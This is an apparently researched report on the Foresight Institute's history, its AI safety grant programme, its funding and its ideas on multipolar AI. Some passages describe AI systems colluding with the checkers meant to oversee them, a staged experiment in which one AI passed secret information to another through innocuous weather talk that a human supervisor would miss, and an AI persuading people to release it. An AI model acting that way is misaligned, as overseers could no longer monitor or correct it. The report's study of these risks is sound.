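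The organisers named three conditions: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and the effort must not create new risks. The talks left all three in doubt. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome thought that somebody could upload a human brain within five years and that scanning one would cost less than $100 million. If both were right, the first emulation would arrive at about the same time as dangerous AI.

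McIntyre's estimate also assumed that a scan would capture what matters. Barry Bentley gave a reason to doubt this from *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. Much of the signalling must therefore take other routes, which a map of the synapses would miss. Renaud Jolivet added that nobody had good computer models of what glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, contribute to its calculations.

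The third condition may be the hardest. Research on emulation could teach AI developers how brains work and so bring AGI closer. Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, argued that an emulation would be an easy case for moral concern because it would closely resemble a person. Experimenting on one or switching it off could be seriously wrong. People with human values have often done terrible things with power, so a copied person who could think much faster and make more copies would also need safeguards.

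Participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A survey of brain-scanning methods won first prize. The second-placed group wanted to emulate a very small set of neurons and check whether the copy had kept a memory, which it estimated would cost at least $550,000. The workshop gave a few people a reason to write proper plans, but with prizes this small, it was far from a programme to build an emulation.

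A larger workshop on neurotechnology and AI safety drew 60 experts to Berkeley in May 2024, according to the Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* (2024). The security meetings continued that month with *AGI: Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios*. By 2026 they had become the Secure and Sovereign AI Workshop, where Duettmann gave the talk "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home". The title suggests an interest in people running AI on computers they control, which is also one purpose of the local computing at the AI Nodes.

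### Did the institute follow its own rule?

In an account of the Foresight Institute's choices, Duettmann wrote that the institute starts with issues it considers important, then weighs how much attention each already receives against how much its own community could contribute. By this reasoning, it left governance when many other groups took it up, and moved to security because it already knew many security experts.

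The rule fits the first meeting well, because few events in 2017 brought so many AI safety organisations together. It fits the second less well, because the 2018 white paper lists ten organisations and public bodies with recent projects on AI policy and describes the choice of topic as part of a wider rise in interest. The institute still called coordination "neglected" that December. It may have meant that the groups were not talking to one another, a narrower gap that a meeting could fill.

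Security fits the rule best. Miller had worked on secure computing for more than thirty years, and the participants in 2017 had already named it as a neglected part of AGI safety. Emulation was a small field, but others had connected it with AI safety before the institute did. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarised an online discussion of the subject that the Carboncopies Foundation had held four years earlier, with Sandberg among the speakers.

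Duettmann also wrote that the institute was considering a return to the coordination meetings because shorter AGI timelines had led to "new interest" in them. Under her rule, new interest from others should count against returning, unless the subject had also become more important. The institute seems to have given urgency about as much weight as neglect, since forecasts of earlier AGI were also the stated reason for the 2017 meeting and the emulation workshop.

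The rule is also too flexible to predict much. It doesn't include a way to measure attention or importance, so almost any choice could satisfy it, and Duettmann stated it after most of the choices had been made. The part about community is more useful, because the institute repeatedly chose subjects that its own people already knew, including nanotechnology. Around the time of the 2023 workshops, Duettmann wrote that molecular nanotechnology still made up most of the institute's fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars.

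## What does it fund in AI safety, and how much of its work is that?

The Foresight Institute has mainly funded AI safety work in neurotechnology, computer security, cooperation among many AI systems, and automated research and forecasting. The grants began in August 2023, and by 2024 the AI safety programme made up about 41% of the institute's spending, excluding staff time. The institute's other work had also grown, so AI safety was mostly an addition to it, not a replacement. Since late 2025 the same grants have also covered longevity and nanotechnology, which makes it harder to tell AI safety apart from the institute's other work.

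### From three areas to four

The institute launched the grants three months after its 2023 workshop on brain emulation. It planned to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year in three areas it considered underexplored. When it applied for more money on the funding site Manifund, the institute explained that a recurring donation supplied about $1 million a year.

By then it had funded ten projects for a total of $440,000, about 18% of the $2.4 million it thought they could have used well. It had no money for twelve other projects it considered worth supporting, which were seeking between $890,000 and $3.1 million. An organisation asking for funds has a strong incentive to overstate demand. But Foresight also acknowledged in its application that the grantees might do poor work, or that the three areas might matter little for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve very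 little.

In late 2024 the Foresight Institute added automated research and forecasting as a fourth funding area and raised the planned total. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) kept the four areas and advertised more than twice as much money.

| Call | Planned total per year | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 million to $1.2 million | Neurotechnology; security and cryptography; safe multipolar AI |
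| Late 2024 | $1.5 million to $2 million | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting |
| 2025 | $4.5 million to $5.5 million | The same four |
| Late 2025, for the AI Nodes | Not given | Security; private AI; cooperative AI; science and forecasting; neurotechnology; longevity; molecular nanotechnology |
| Deadline of 31 October 2026 | Not given | Local computing; coordination and accountability; AI-first science |

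The 2025 call excluded general research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, because many other funders already focused on it. The institute's grants would instead strengthen the people and computer systems around the AI. This division of labour is sensible as long as others solve the alignment problem.

### Neurotechnology

The neurotechnology grants depend on the idea that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. The institute hoped to speed up brain emulation enough that trustworthy, human-like software would exist by the time AGI arrives. Scanning a brain may take too long, so the grants also cover a cheaper shortcut called "lo-fi" emulation. For example, researchers might film a laboratory mouse for its whole life and train a model to predict what it does next. If the predictions were good enough, the model would behave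 like the mouse without anyone having to map the mouse's brain.

This shortcut gives up much of the reason for wanting an emulation. A scanned brain might keep a person's values because it keeps the structure that produces them. Training a model on video copies the behaviour without that structure, so the model may act quite differently in situations the camera never recorded. Companies already train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and that has not made the models reliably safe.

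The grants also cover brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. With a good enough interface, a person might follow what an AI system is doing more closely and correct it sooner. But a faster connection will not help much if the person cannot think fast enough to use it, and an attacker might use the same connection to reach the brain. In its second 2025 call, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), the Foresight Institute therefore asks for secure interfaces. It also asks for AI designs based on biology, which it hopes will be more robust and easier to align.

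### Security

In its funding calls, Foresight asks for work on the principle of least authority, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage an AI system can do. For example, an AI assistant that books travel might get access to only a calendar and a payment card with a $500 limit. If someone hijacks the assistant, or it pursues the wrong goal, its owner could lose $500 and some privacy, but not the contents of a bank account.

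This works only if the software that enforces the limit has no serious flaws. One remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The calls cite seL4, the operating system core that participants had recommended at the institute's 2017 meeting, as a model. Another remedy is automated red-teaming, in which AI attacks a system to find flaws for its owners to repair. Attackers can use the same tools, so the owners benefit only if they repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

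The case for security is the strongest of the four areas' because its protections do not depend on the AI's goals. But people give AI systems access to make them more useful. An assistant that runs a company's accounts needs authority that would be dangerous if misused, whatever has been proved about the operating system.

### Many AI systems at once

If no single AI system is in charge, safety depends partly on how the systems interact. The grants support simulations and game theory research to find rules that make cooperation more rewarding than cheating. They also cover work on principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acting on another person's behalf has different aims and usually knows more than that person.

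Suppose one AI system does a job and another checks it, missing one serious fault in ten. A second checker that makes its mistakes independently would cut the misses to one in a hundred, and a third to one in a thousand. But if all three checkers are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same faults, and the rate could stay at one in ten. If they collude with the system they are checking, they may report nothing. Developers therefore need ways to detect collusion before they can rely on extra AI overseers.

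Simulated agents may also behave differently from the systems that companies deploy. Foresight recognises this problem in its second 2025 call and says it is particularly interested in real-world tests.

### Automated research and forecasting

The fourth area would use AI to speed up the research needed to make AGI safe. In its 2025 programme, Foresight asks for open-source tools that review scientific literature, suggest hypotheses and design experiments. These tools would help almost any scientist, including those building more powerful AI, which weakens the case for calling them safety tools.

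Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn how to control AGI but only five to build it. If AI doubles the speed of both, learning to control AGI will take five years and building it will take two and a half, so AGI will still arrive first. To reverse the order, safety research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AGI work, and there is no reason to expect that from a general research assistant.

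Forecasting has a clearer connection to safety, because a system that continuously updates its estimates of technological risks could warn people in time to act. It would be cheap compared with brain emulation, though its value depends on whether anyone with power listens to the warnings.

### What did the institute actually give away?

Grantable's *The Foresight Institute*, a database entry for grant seekers, reports that the institute made 11 grants totalling $779,000 in 2024. This figure is correct but covers only grants to organisations in the United States. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, which uses data from the 2024 tax return, also lists $596,000 in foreign grants and $93,500 in grants to individuals in the United States. The full total was $1,468,345, so Grantable's figure leaves out 47% of the money.

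Nine of the 11 payments were research grants, worth $748,845 together. The largest went to Empiriqal ($145,419), the AI safety group FAR AI ($107,110) and the University of Pennsylvania ($100,000). The other two payments, listed on the return as "general purpose", were $20,000 to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Some of the money for individuals may have been for prizes or fellowships. Even without that money and the two general-purpose payments, the institute gave away about $1.34 million, so it kept the promise it made in 2023. The total was a little less than the $1.5 million to $2 million announced late in 2024, but that range was for future giving.

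The 2025 figure is much harder to believe without a later tax return. Even its lower end, $4.5 million, was more than the institute spent on everything in 2024. At the end of that year, the institute held $1.42 million in gifts reserved for AI safety, less than a third of that $4.5 million. It also had $4.67 million in unrestricted funds, but spending most of that on grants would have left little for anything else. The institute probably expected large new donations, but its latest public tax return covers 2024 and so doesn't show whether they arrived.

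### Grantees and results

The clearest result of the grants is a report, *The State of Brain Emulation*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. It examines how far researchers are from emulating a human brain, and the Foresight Institute announced in November 2025 that it had funded it. The institute is unsure of its own plan and had invited applicants to explore why an area might not help with AI safety, as well as why it might. A survey is a useful and cheap way to start.

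Other results are harder to trace to particular grants. FAR AI tests advanced AI systems for weaknesses, and MATS, which received $70,000, trains new AI safety researchers. Both have other sources of money, and the tax return lists each payment only as a research grant, so readers can't tell from it which of their papers or trainees the institute paid for. Both are also well known in AI safety, so the institute did not fund only groups that others had neglected, though it may have funded neglected projects within them.

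The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call for proposals, which closed in October 2026, lists past grantees, including Gernot Heiser of the University of New South Wales, who led the development of seL4. His team published seL4's central proof in 2009, long before the institute offered AI grants, so the proof explains why he was a good choice but is not a result of the programme.

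Another is Dean Thomas of the University of Glasgow, who wants to make chemistry programmable. A researcher would submit a digital design, and an automated laboratory would run the experiment and return standardised results. Chemists now do much of this work by hand, in ways that others find hard to reproduce. Thomas has won a place on an accelerator that turns research ideas into full programmes. If this works, it could provide better data for training AI and help chemists build molecular machines, but its connection to AI safety is indirect.

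The list also includes Mark Miller and Lisa Thiergart, who had both spoken at the institute's workshops. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and fits Duettmann's policy of choosing subjects the institute's community already knows, but it makes independent review more important. Under the first 2025 call, at least three technical advisers would assess each proposal that passed an initial check, and applicants had to disclose their connections to the institute.

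Grantees must also report regularly on their spending and compare their progress with agreed milestones. The calls allow the institute to publicise projects but do not commit it to publishing these reports. Publishing them would be the simplest way to let outsiders judge whether the programme works.

### The AI Nodes

In November 2025 the institute announced that it would open hubs in San Francisco and Berlin and tie most of its grants to them. It would accept applicants who wanted only money "in exceptional cases". The programme had funded university laboratories as far away as Sydney, so this was a big change. The institute wanted grantees to meet and help one another, and accepted that many good researchers would not move or travel.

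The institute may not control the two hubs equally. The 2026 call describes both as the institute's own, but the Foresight Institute's job advertisement *node manager berlin* says a local collaborator was launching the Berlin hub with the institute's support. A third hub, in Cape Town, is a joint project with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

The change in subjects was at least as important. In 2025 the Foresight Institute had refused to consider medical research or any project outside AI safety. It now offered grants in seven areas, including longevity and molecular nanotechnology, provided that AI did most of the work. Some of the other areas continued the safety programme. For example, the institute argued that security work done by people could not keep up with attacks by AI, and it wanted systems that would find and repair flaws on their own. It also wanted private AI, which would let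 users such as hospitals have an AI system analyse patient records without revealing them to the company that owns the computer.

By the October 2026 deadline, the institute had rearranged its subjects into three layers. Security was no longer one of them, although it had been the area best suited to the institute's experience. In the call, the institute says that other areas also matter and that it chose ones it considers largely neglected, so it may have decided that others were now covering security.

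#### Local computing

The first layer would help people and communities own the computers that run their AI. Someone who depends on a large company's data centre can lose access, face higher prices or have their work watched. With their own hardware and a model they are free to copy, they can keep working whatever the company decides. The institute hopes this will stop a few organisations from controlling everyone else through AI.

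The call lists two dangers, the concentration of power and the development of "civilization-destroying capabilities". Local computing helps with the first but could make the second worse, because no company or government can easily monitor or switch off an AI system on a private machine. These hubs are probably too small to have much effect either way, since the institute's typical grant of $30,000 to $100,000 is a tiny fraction of what a leading AI company's data centre costs.

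#### Coordination and accountability

The second layer covers ways for people and AI systems to work together without a central controller, and ways to hold AI developers accountable for the risks they create. AI insurance is the most concrete proposal. Like the insurance in the replicator guidelines, it could offer lower premiums to developers with good safeguards.

Insurers need records of past losses to set a fair price, and they have few for advanced AI. Insurance could cover fraud or a failed medical device, but it is no better suited to human extinction than it was to gray goo. The institute plans to award smaller grants for insurance and governance than for most other subjects, which seems reasonable because studying a policy usually costs less than building a laboratory or a computer cluster.

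#### AI-first science

The third layer includes automated nanotechnology, brain emulation, and biological research on replacing body parts, enhancing people, and preserving them at low temperatures. In nanotechnology, an AI system might propose a molecular machine, simulate it, direct laboratory equipment to build it, and use the results to improve the next design.

The call describes this layer as "the work a good AI transition makes possible", which makes it a benefit of safe AI rather than a way to achieve it. This is a big change for brain emulation, which entered the programme in 2023 as a defence against unsafe AGI. But the published criteria still include how far a project would reduce existential risks from AI. An excellent nanomachine design could score badly on that criterion unless the reviewers apply it loosely.

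The smaller typical grants may also mean a smaller programme. At $100,000 or less per grant, the institute would need to make at least 45 grants to give away the $4.5 million it advertised in 2025. It allows larger grants for the right project, so the number of awards will be a better guide to the programme's size than the stated grant range.

### Where did the money come from?

The institute was very small for most of the 2010s. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, part of its database of nonprofit tax returns, lists the institute's income and spending for each year from 2010.

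| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 |
| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 |
| 2021 | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 |
| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 |
| 2023 | $3,557,013 | $2,623,084 |
| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 |

The institute's income more than tripled in 2021, and by 2022, the year before the AI grants began, it was almost five times its 2020 level. Nearly all of the increase came from donations. The grants therefore did not start the growth, but the institute was already holding meetings on AI, so it is unclear from the returns whether an interest in AI attracted the new donors.

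Most of the jump in 2024 came from a single gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $4.49 million, which made up 48% of that year's income. The gift was larger than the institute's total income from 2010 to 2020, which was $3.86 million. Without it, income in 2024 would still have risen by more than a third.

The Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) show that large cryptocurrency gifts came with the condition that the institute use the money for AI safety and an endowment. At the end of 2024, it held $2.03 million in an endowment for brain emulation and $1.42 million for AI safety. A year earlier, all its gifts with conditions attached had totalled only $412,722. A gift this large can determine much of an institute's programme for several years, though the institute is free to refuse it.

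The accounts do not name the donor, and US law lets public charities leave donors' names out of the tax returns they publish. The Manifund application also does not name the donor of the recurring $1 million a year, who may or may not be the same. Granted AI's *The Foresight Institute*, another database entry, lists $186,000 from three foundations. Even if all of it had arrived in 2024, it would have been about 2% of that year's income.

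Sponsors are easier to identify, but they give less. Sponsorship packages for the institute's 2026 conference in San Francisco cost $10,000 to $25,000. The institute's event page, *Vision Weekend United Kingdom*, describes the 2026 London conference as "powered by" organisations including Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It does not specify whether they contributed money, speakers or something else. The public therefore still does not know who the AI programme's main supporters are, which is unfortunate because the programme is concerned with the concentration of power.

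### How much of the work is AI safety?

Foresight spent $1,521,588 on its AI safety programme, about 41% of its total spending of $3,749,518, according to its audited accounts. Almost all of this was probably grants, since the amount is close to the total for grants in the tax return. The 41% is therefore a low estimate of AI safety's share of Foresight's work, as it leaves out most of the staff time and the AI workshops listed under other headings.

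A higher estimate would give the AI programme a share of the overheads. The institute's direct programme costs in 2024 were mainly for AI safety, events, awards and a small general category, and AI safety made up about 67% of them. If salaries, contractors and administration were divided in the same way, AI safety would account for about two-thirds of total spending. That is probably too high, since organising a conference takes more staff time per dollar than making a grant. The real share was most likely between two-fifths and two-thirds.

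AI safety's share of the institute's work looks smaller when measured by activities. The 2024 return describes technical workshops on nanotechnology, longevity, computing, neurotechnology and space, and more than 40 fellows spread across those subjects. Events brought in $580,641, nearly covering their $610,730 cost, so the institute could hold events on varied subjects while most of its donors' money for outside projects went to AI safety.

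The institute added AI safety work without cutting its older work. Excluding the AI safety programme, it spent about $2.23 million in 2024, more than its entire budget in 2022 and over five times its budget in 2020. Some of that money paid for staff who worked on AI, and prices had risen, but neither is likely to explain such a large increase.

### What remains of nanotechnology?

Duettmann said that nanotechnology still took up most of the institute's fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars. This is consistent with the accounts, because those activities cost little. All the institute's awards cost $32,520 in 2024, less than 1% of spending, so they are a poor guide to where most of the money goes. The fund for the Feynman Prizes held $421,984, enough to pay for every award at that rate for about 13 years.

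The institute also held a workshop on designing working nanomachines in October 2024, the day after an event with Drexler to launch a platform for molecular engineering. Stephane Redon, a former fellow of the institute, runs a company that makes SAMSON, a program for building and simulating devices from individual atoms. The company made SAMSON free for non-commercial use in 2025. Work of this kind is close to the design work that Drexler had expected engineers to start before anyone could build an assembler.

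The institute still described its focus in the audited accounts as "molecular machine nanotechnology, longevity, and computer science", in that order. Two years later, its fortieth-anniversary conference had seven themes, with "Secure & Sovereign AI" listed first and molecular manufacturing further down, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026*. Ralph Merkle, who had helped write the replicator guidelines, was among the speakers.

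The institute still pursues nanotechnology as a goal but treats it much less as a danger. When it announced the AI Nodes, it asked for AI that could help design, simulate, build and assemble nanomachines. The short description did not mention replicators or any other risk from the machines themselves. Faster progress seems to be a reason to pay more attention to those risks, because a detailed design tool is more useful to a careless builder than a popular book is.

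Duettmann started the AI grants. She was the institute's president and chief executive until October 2026 and now sits on its board of directors, according to the Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*. The latest call for proposals closed on October 31, and review takes about three months, so the first awards since she left that post should come around the end of January 2027.

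## Which ideas carried over from replicators to AI, and which did not?

The Foresight Institute still prefers defence to prohibition, distrusts central control, and wants safety built into machines. It has dropped the rule that only responsible developers should have the most powerful tools. Its specific safeguards for replicators carried over least well, because they depend on a designer having specified every part of the machine.

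### How strong are the links?

Three people from the 1999 guidelines workshop connect the two periods: Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and James Bennett. Miller later wrote about AI for the Foresight Institute and received one of its AI grants. He, Peterson and Allison Duettmann wrote *Gaming the Future*, a book on cooperation and AI, and Bennett commented on a draft. In the updated online edition, Duettmann (2024) thanked Bennett and wrote that the book gives context for the institute's AI grants. In November 2026, Peterson was the institute's interim president, and the institute listed Bennett as a director.

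The same people can hold two unrelated ideas, so their writings are better evidence that one idea came from the other. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from about 2017, directly compares the dangers of nanotechnology and AI and credits several proposals to *Engines of Creation*. For other links, the only evidence is that the same people held both ideas, or that the ideas are similar, which may be a coincidence.

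| Idea about nanotechnology | Idea about AI | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Active shields against replicators | Defences that watch one another | Stated by participants |
| Active shields against replicators | AI that finds and repairs security flaws | Stated indirectly, through the book |
| Distrust of bans and central control | Opposition to a single dominant AI | Stated for central control; shared people for bans |
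| Factories of specialised machines | Many limited AI services | Shared author, Eric Drexler |
| Vitamins and broadcast control | Secure computing | Shared people, though the computing ideas are older |
| Insurance discounts for safe developers | AI insurance | Resemblance |
| Rules against self-replicating machines | Red lines for self-replicating AI | Resemblance |

### Defence in place of prohibition

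Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued that protection against some threats would also protect against others. Living cells are one kind of molecular machinery, so a world that could stop any attack with advanced nanotechnology could also stop an engineered virus. Likewise, a world safe from hostile AGI would already be safe from ordinary hackers. They concluded that work on biological and computer security is useful practice for the harder problems. That work is not enough on its own, because defenses that stop today's attackers may not stop more capable ones.

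They also revived Drexler's active shield. They thought it would be much easier to stop an attack than to prevent anyone from preparing one. But the shield would have to watch small laboratories whose work looks like ordinary chemistry, which could require an extraordinary amount of surveillance. They wanted automated monitors that would encrypt their recordings and reveal them only when they met agreed criteria for a threat.

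William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, had tried something similar with a system called ThinThread. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The precedent is discouraging, because the agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

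Bill Joy warned in 2000 that a shield might attack what it was meant to protect. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, proposed dividing the shield among many parties. The parts would watch one another and combine against any that misbehaved. This should work better against violence than against spying, because the other parts can see a robot attack someone, but a monitor that secretly passes on private information may look like an honest one.

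The parties would also have to switch on the shield at the same time. A country that finished first could use the shield to dominate the others, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. The authors had no simple answer to this and admitted to a "great fear" that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

The Foresight Institute's 2025 grants for AI in security support a more modest kind of defence. The institute wanted systems that would only repair software and prove that it was sound, which does not require a monopoly of force.

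Otto and Martin pointed out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) that defensive AI has to work within the law, which an attacker can ignore. This matters little for repairs, because owners can authorise work on their own computers, but much more if a defender has to shut down a hostile AI running on somebody else's computers in another country.

The guidelines had argued that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. *Gaming the Future* treats small minorities as much less of a threat. It argues that if 99% of people keep to voluntary safety controls, the rest of civilisation can help deal with the other 1%. But if defenders can handle 1% of developers, they can presumably also handle the 0.01% who evade a ban. The argument against bans therefore depends on Freitas and Merkle's point that a ban would hold back the defenders.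 That is plausible for computer security, where defenders and attackers use much the same tools. It is less clear for the most capable AI models, because defenders could still use existing models if building larger ones were banned.

### Cooperation among many powers

The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* applies the distrust of central control to AI. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue in its AI chapter, *Welcome New Players*, that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because people and institutions together solve problems that none could solve alone, and that it serves human interests fairly well, because much of it runs on voluntary exchange. People usually agree to a trade only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary trades tend to make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

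The authors therefore want AI systems to join this arrangement as additional participants. They see two dangers in trying to build a single AI to run the world well. Its makers would have to decide what is good for everyone, which philosophers have failed to agree on for thousands of years. Rival powers might also start a war to prevent the takeover if they believed the AI could succeed, even if it could not.

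Miller, Peterson and Duettmann take the US Constitution as their model. Its framers could not count on having good rulers, so they gave each office limited powers and set the offices against one another. This made government slower but tyranny less likely. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann want many AI systems with different owners and goals to restrain one another in the same way. They quote Drexler's suggestion in *Engines of Creation* that "AI systems can control AI systems".

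Peter McCluskey's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) makes the best objection to checks and balances. They work only if the parties have trouble conspiring, and AI systems may cooperate with one another much better than they do with people. They might exchange ideas directly in the form their networks use, or read one another's code before making a deal. McCluskey compared people's position to that of cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care but have no say when humans organise to have them neutered.

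The book's current online text accepts much of this. It describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt, whom the institute has also funded, and his colleagues. They gave an AI adviser bad inside news about Microsoft and told it to keep the news secret, but allowed it to discuss the weather. Asked about the company's shares, the adviser mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would probably have missed the meaning, but a second AI worked it out and changed its investment decision. The test was staged, but it shows that a human supervisor can read every message between two systems and still miss information passed between them.

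Another reply relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee people a living. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for five cents, nobody has a reason to pay that person more than five cents for it.

Peterson and colleagues had already seen this problem. They proposed that people should own capital, and borrowed the idea of an Inheritance Day from *Engines of Creation*. On that day, everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Trustees would release most of each share gradually, so that inexperienced owners could not lose everything at once. The plan would not take property from anybody, but the shares would have value only if powerful AI systems respected people's claims to those resources.

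It is also hard to say what counts as voluntary. McCluskey gave the example of waste heat. Every computer produces some, so enough AI systems could make the Earth too hot for people without attacking anyone. Freitas had found that heat would limit the growth of replicators, while in McCluskey's example heat is a possible harm from peaceful growth. Somebody would have to set and enforce a limit, which is difficult if every participant must agree.

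The claim that civilisation has already been tested against superintelligences is weaker than it looks, because governments and companies, though more capable than any individual, have always depended on people who could refuse to take part. The book's own chapter on physical threats warns that robots would remove this obstacle to illegitimate orders. The last chapter, *Iterate the Game*, also acknowledges that the book's enforcement system departs from the unplanned order praised in the book.

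Even so, their case against a single ruler is strong. A world government with enough power to stop every dangerous project would attract people who wanted that power, and one failure at the top could affect everyone. McCluskey accepted that a world dictator would be frightening but objected to their view that humanity must prevent one "at all costs". He would rather live under an AI that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than die. Avoiding dictatorship would not justify a policy of many competing powers if that policy made extinction much more likely.

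### Services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a different way to avoid a single dominant AI. Many earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence as one agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler started from the systems developers were actually making, which performed particular tasks with limited time and resources. He called these tasks services and expected AI to provide more and more of them until they covered everything people wanted done.

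One of these services would develop new services. AI tools would help researchers build better AI tools, so progress could speed up without any one system trying to improve itself. In his 2018 talk, Drexler used translation to show how a very capable system could still be limited. To translate any book well, a system might need to understand chemistry, history and human motives, but it would only take in one text and produce another, with no plans for what to do afterwards.

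Drexler accepted that some services would be agents. A self-driving car has to plan and act, but only to complete a journey. For larger decisions, he expected AI to offer people several options and explain the trade-offs. He deliberately chose a difficult example, military planning, in which commanders would compare the effects of each plan on enemy forces, civilians and international opinion. He thought they would want to make this choice themselves because they would not want to give up their power.

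Drexler's later proposal to replace the all-purpose AI agent with a collection of specialised services resembles the factory of specialised machines that he and Chris Phoenix proposed in 2004 in place of the self-copying assembler. In both cases, people would get nearly all the benefits without building the most dangerous machine. The argument for the factory persuaded the institute to change its guidelines, but the argument for AI services is harder to apply, because there is a large market for AI agents and there was never one for assemblers that could survive in the wild.

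Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019), he called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. The main difficulty is that people have reasons to want an agent with an open-ended job. An owner who wants money may prefer a system that keeps looking for new ways to earn it over one that stops to ask for a decision. Military commanders may also stop choosing between options themselves if the delay would let a faster enemy win.

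Another objection is that many limited systems could work together against people. Drexler's remedies included having different systems propose and criticise answers, giving each one only the information it needed, and using systems that did not remember earlier tasks. McCluskey thought the burden of these measures was reasonable, but that ordinary developers would not accept it unless they were already worried about collusion. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time for a more stable solution.

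In 2018 Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything in the world with a single objective. Developers soon gave language models a very wide range of abilities by training them mainly to predict text. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years* (2023), Drexler wrote that these models were far from anything he had anticipated, but that his general account still fitted quite well. That claim is fair for a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but less convincing for the agents that companies now build from the same models, which can plan and act for hours with little supervision.

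Drexler's account is therefore more useful as advice than as a forecast. Developers can still choose to give a general model a narrow task, a deadline and few permissions, but they have to keep making that choice even when a less limited system would be more profitable.

### Safety built into the design

Vitamins and broadcast control make a replicator safer by withholding something it needs, and secure computing makes a program safer by withholding permissions. Miller worked on both, but the computing idea did not come from the guidelines. He had applied it to software markets in 1988, and Peterson and colleagues traced the basic technique to work published in 1966.

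They thought the great advantage of secure computing for AI safety was that a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. Nobody can find two even numbers that add up to an odd one, no matter how clever they are. Likewise, if engineers have proved that no series of requests can open a certain file, a superintelligence cannot find a series that does.

The proof still depends on its assumptions. Engineers prove things about a description of the computer, but the real chip may contain a fault or a backdoor. They could guard against this with open chip designs and randomised layouts, but the authors estimated that such hardware would be at least ten times slower. They also reported that secure software struggles to attract users if it costs even 3% more to run.

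They therefore compared computer security to earthquake safety. Cities require owners to strengthen old buildings during renovations rather than demolish them all. Secure software could likewise spread inside existing systems until it replaced them. They hoped cryptocurrency would help, because thieves quickly find weak programs there. In 2016 a thief used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to take about $60 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. The underlying network had worked correctly, and its users agreed to rewrite the record to undo the theft, but the damage from a hostile AI may not be reversible.

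An AI could also leave a secure system by persuading someone to let it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised this possibility, but Peterson and colleagues thought it implausible that people would be that gullible, and suggested experiments to measure how gullible they are. The AI may not need to persuade anyone, since people already give AI systems wide access.

### Self-regulation and insurance

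In version 3.7 of the guidelines, the Foresight Institute suggested self-regulation and cheaper insurance for compliant developers, and said that governments or professional bodies might one day use laboratory certificates and unannounced inspections. In version 6, Jacobstein wrote that professional ethics and norms were at least as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices, though he did not rule out laws.

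The institute's 2026 call for AI projects also includes insurance, but puts more emphasis on independent assessment. *Gaming the Future* describes one possible system, based on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets. Developers and other interested parties would agree on standards, and outside evaluators would check each AI model against them. Cryptography could keep the models secret.

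This is better than letting developers score themselves. It is also better timed, because AI companies already exist, while no company sold assemblers in 2000. But neither the call nor the book's chapter on AI credits the guidelines, and car owners had been buying compulsory insurance for decades, so the idea may not have come from the earlier work despite the resemblance.

### Responsible actors or open source?

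The institute changed its position most on who should have powerful tools. The guidelines would have restricted the means of developing molecular manufacturing to responsible actors. Developers were to protect their designs and encrypt the instructions for their machines, partly to prevent copying.

The Foresight Institute's 2026 call for *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* instead requires grantees to publish their code, data and results as open source. The institute also funds work on local computing. This openness is fairly new even in its AI work. In its 2025 grant policy, the institute promised to respect confidential parts of a project.

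The case for restriction depends on how many people could misuse a tool. Suppose one owner in ten million would use it to cause a catastrophe. The chance that any of a thousand owners would do so is about 0.01%, but with a billion owners, about a hundred would. Publishing a design is also hard to undo, because anyone may have kept a copy.

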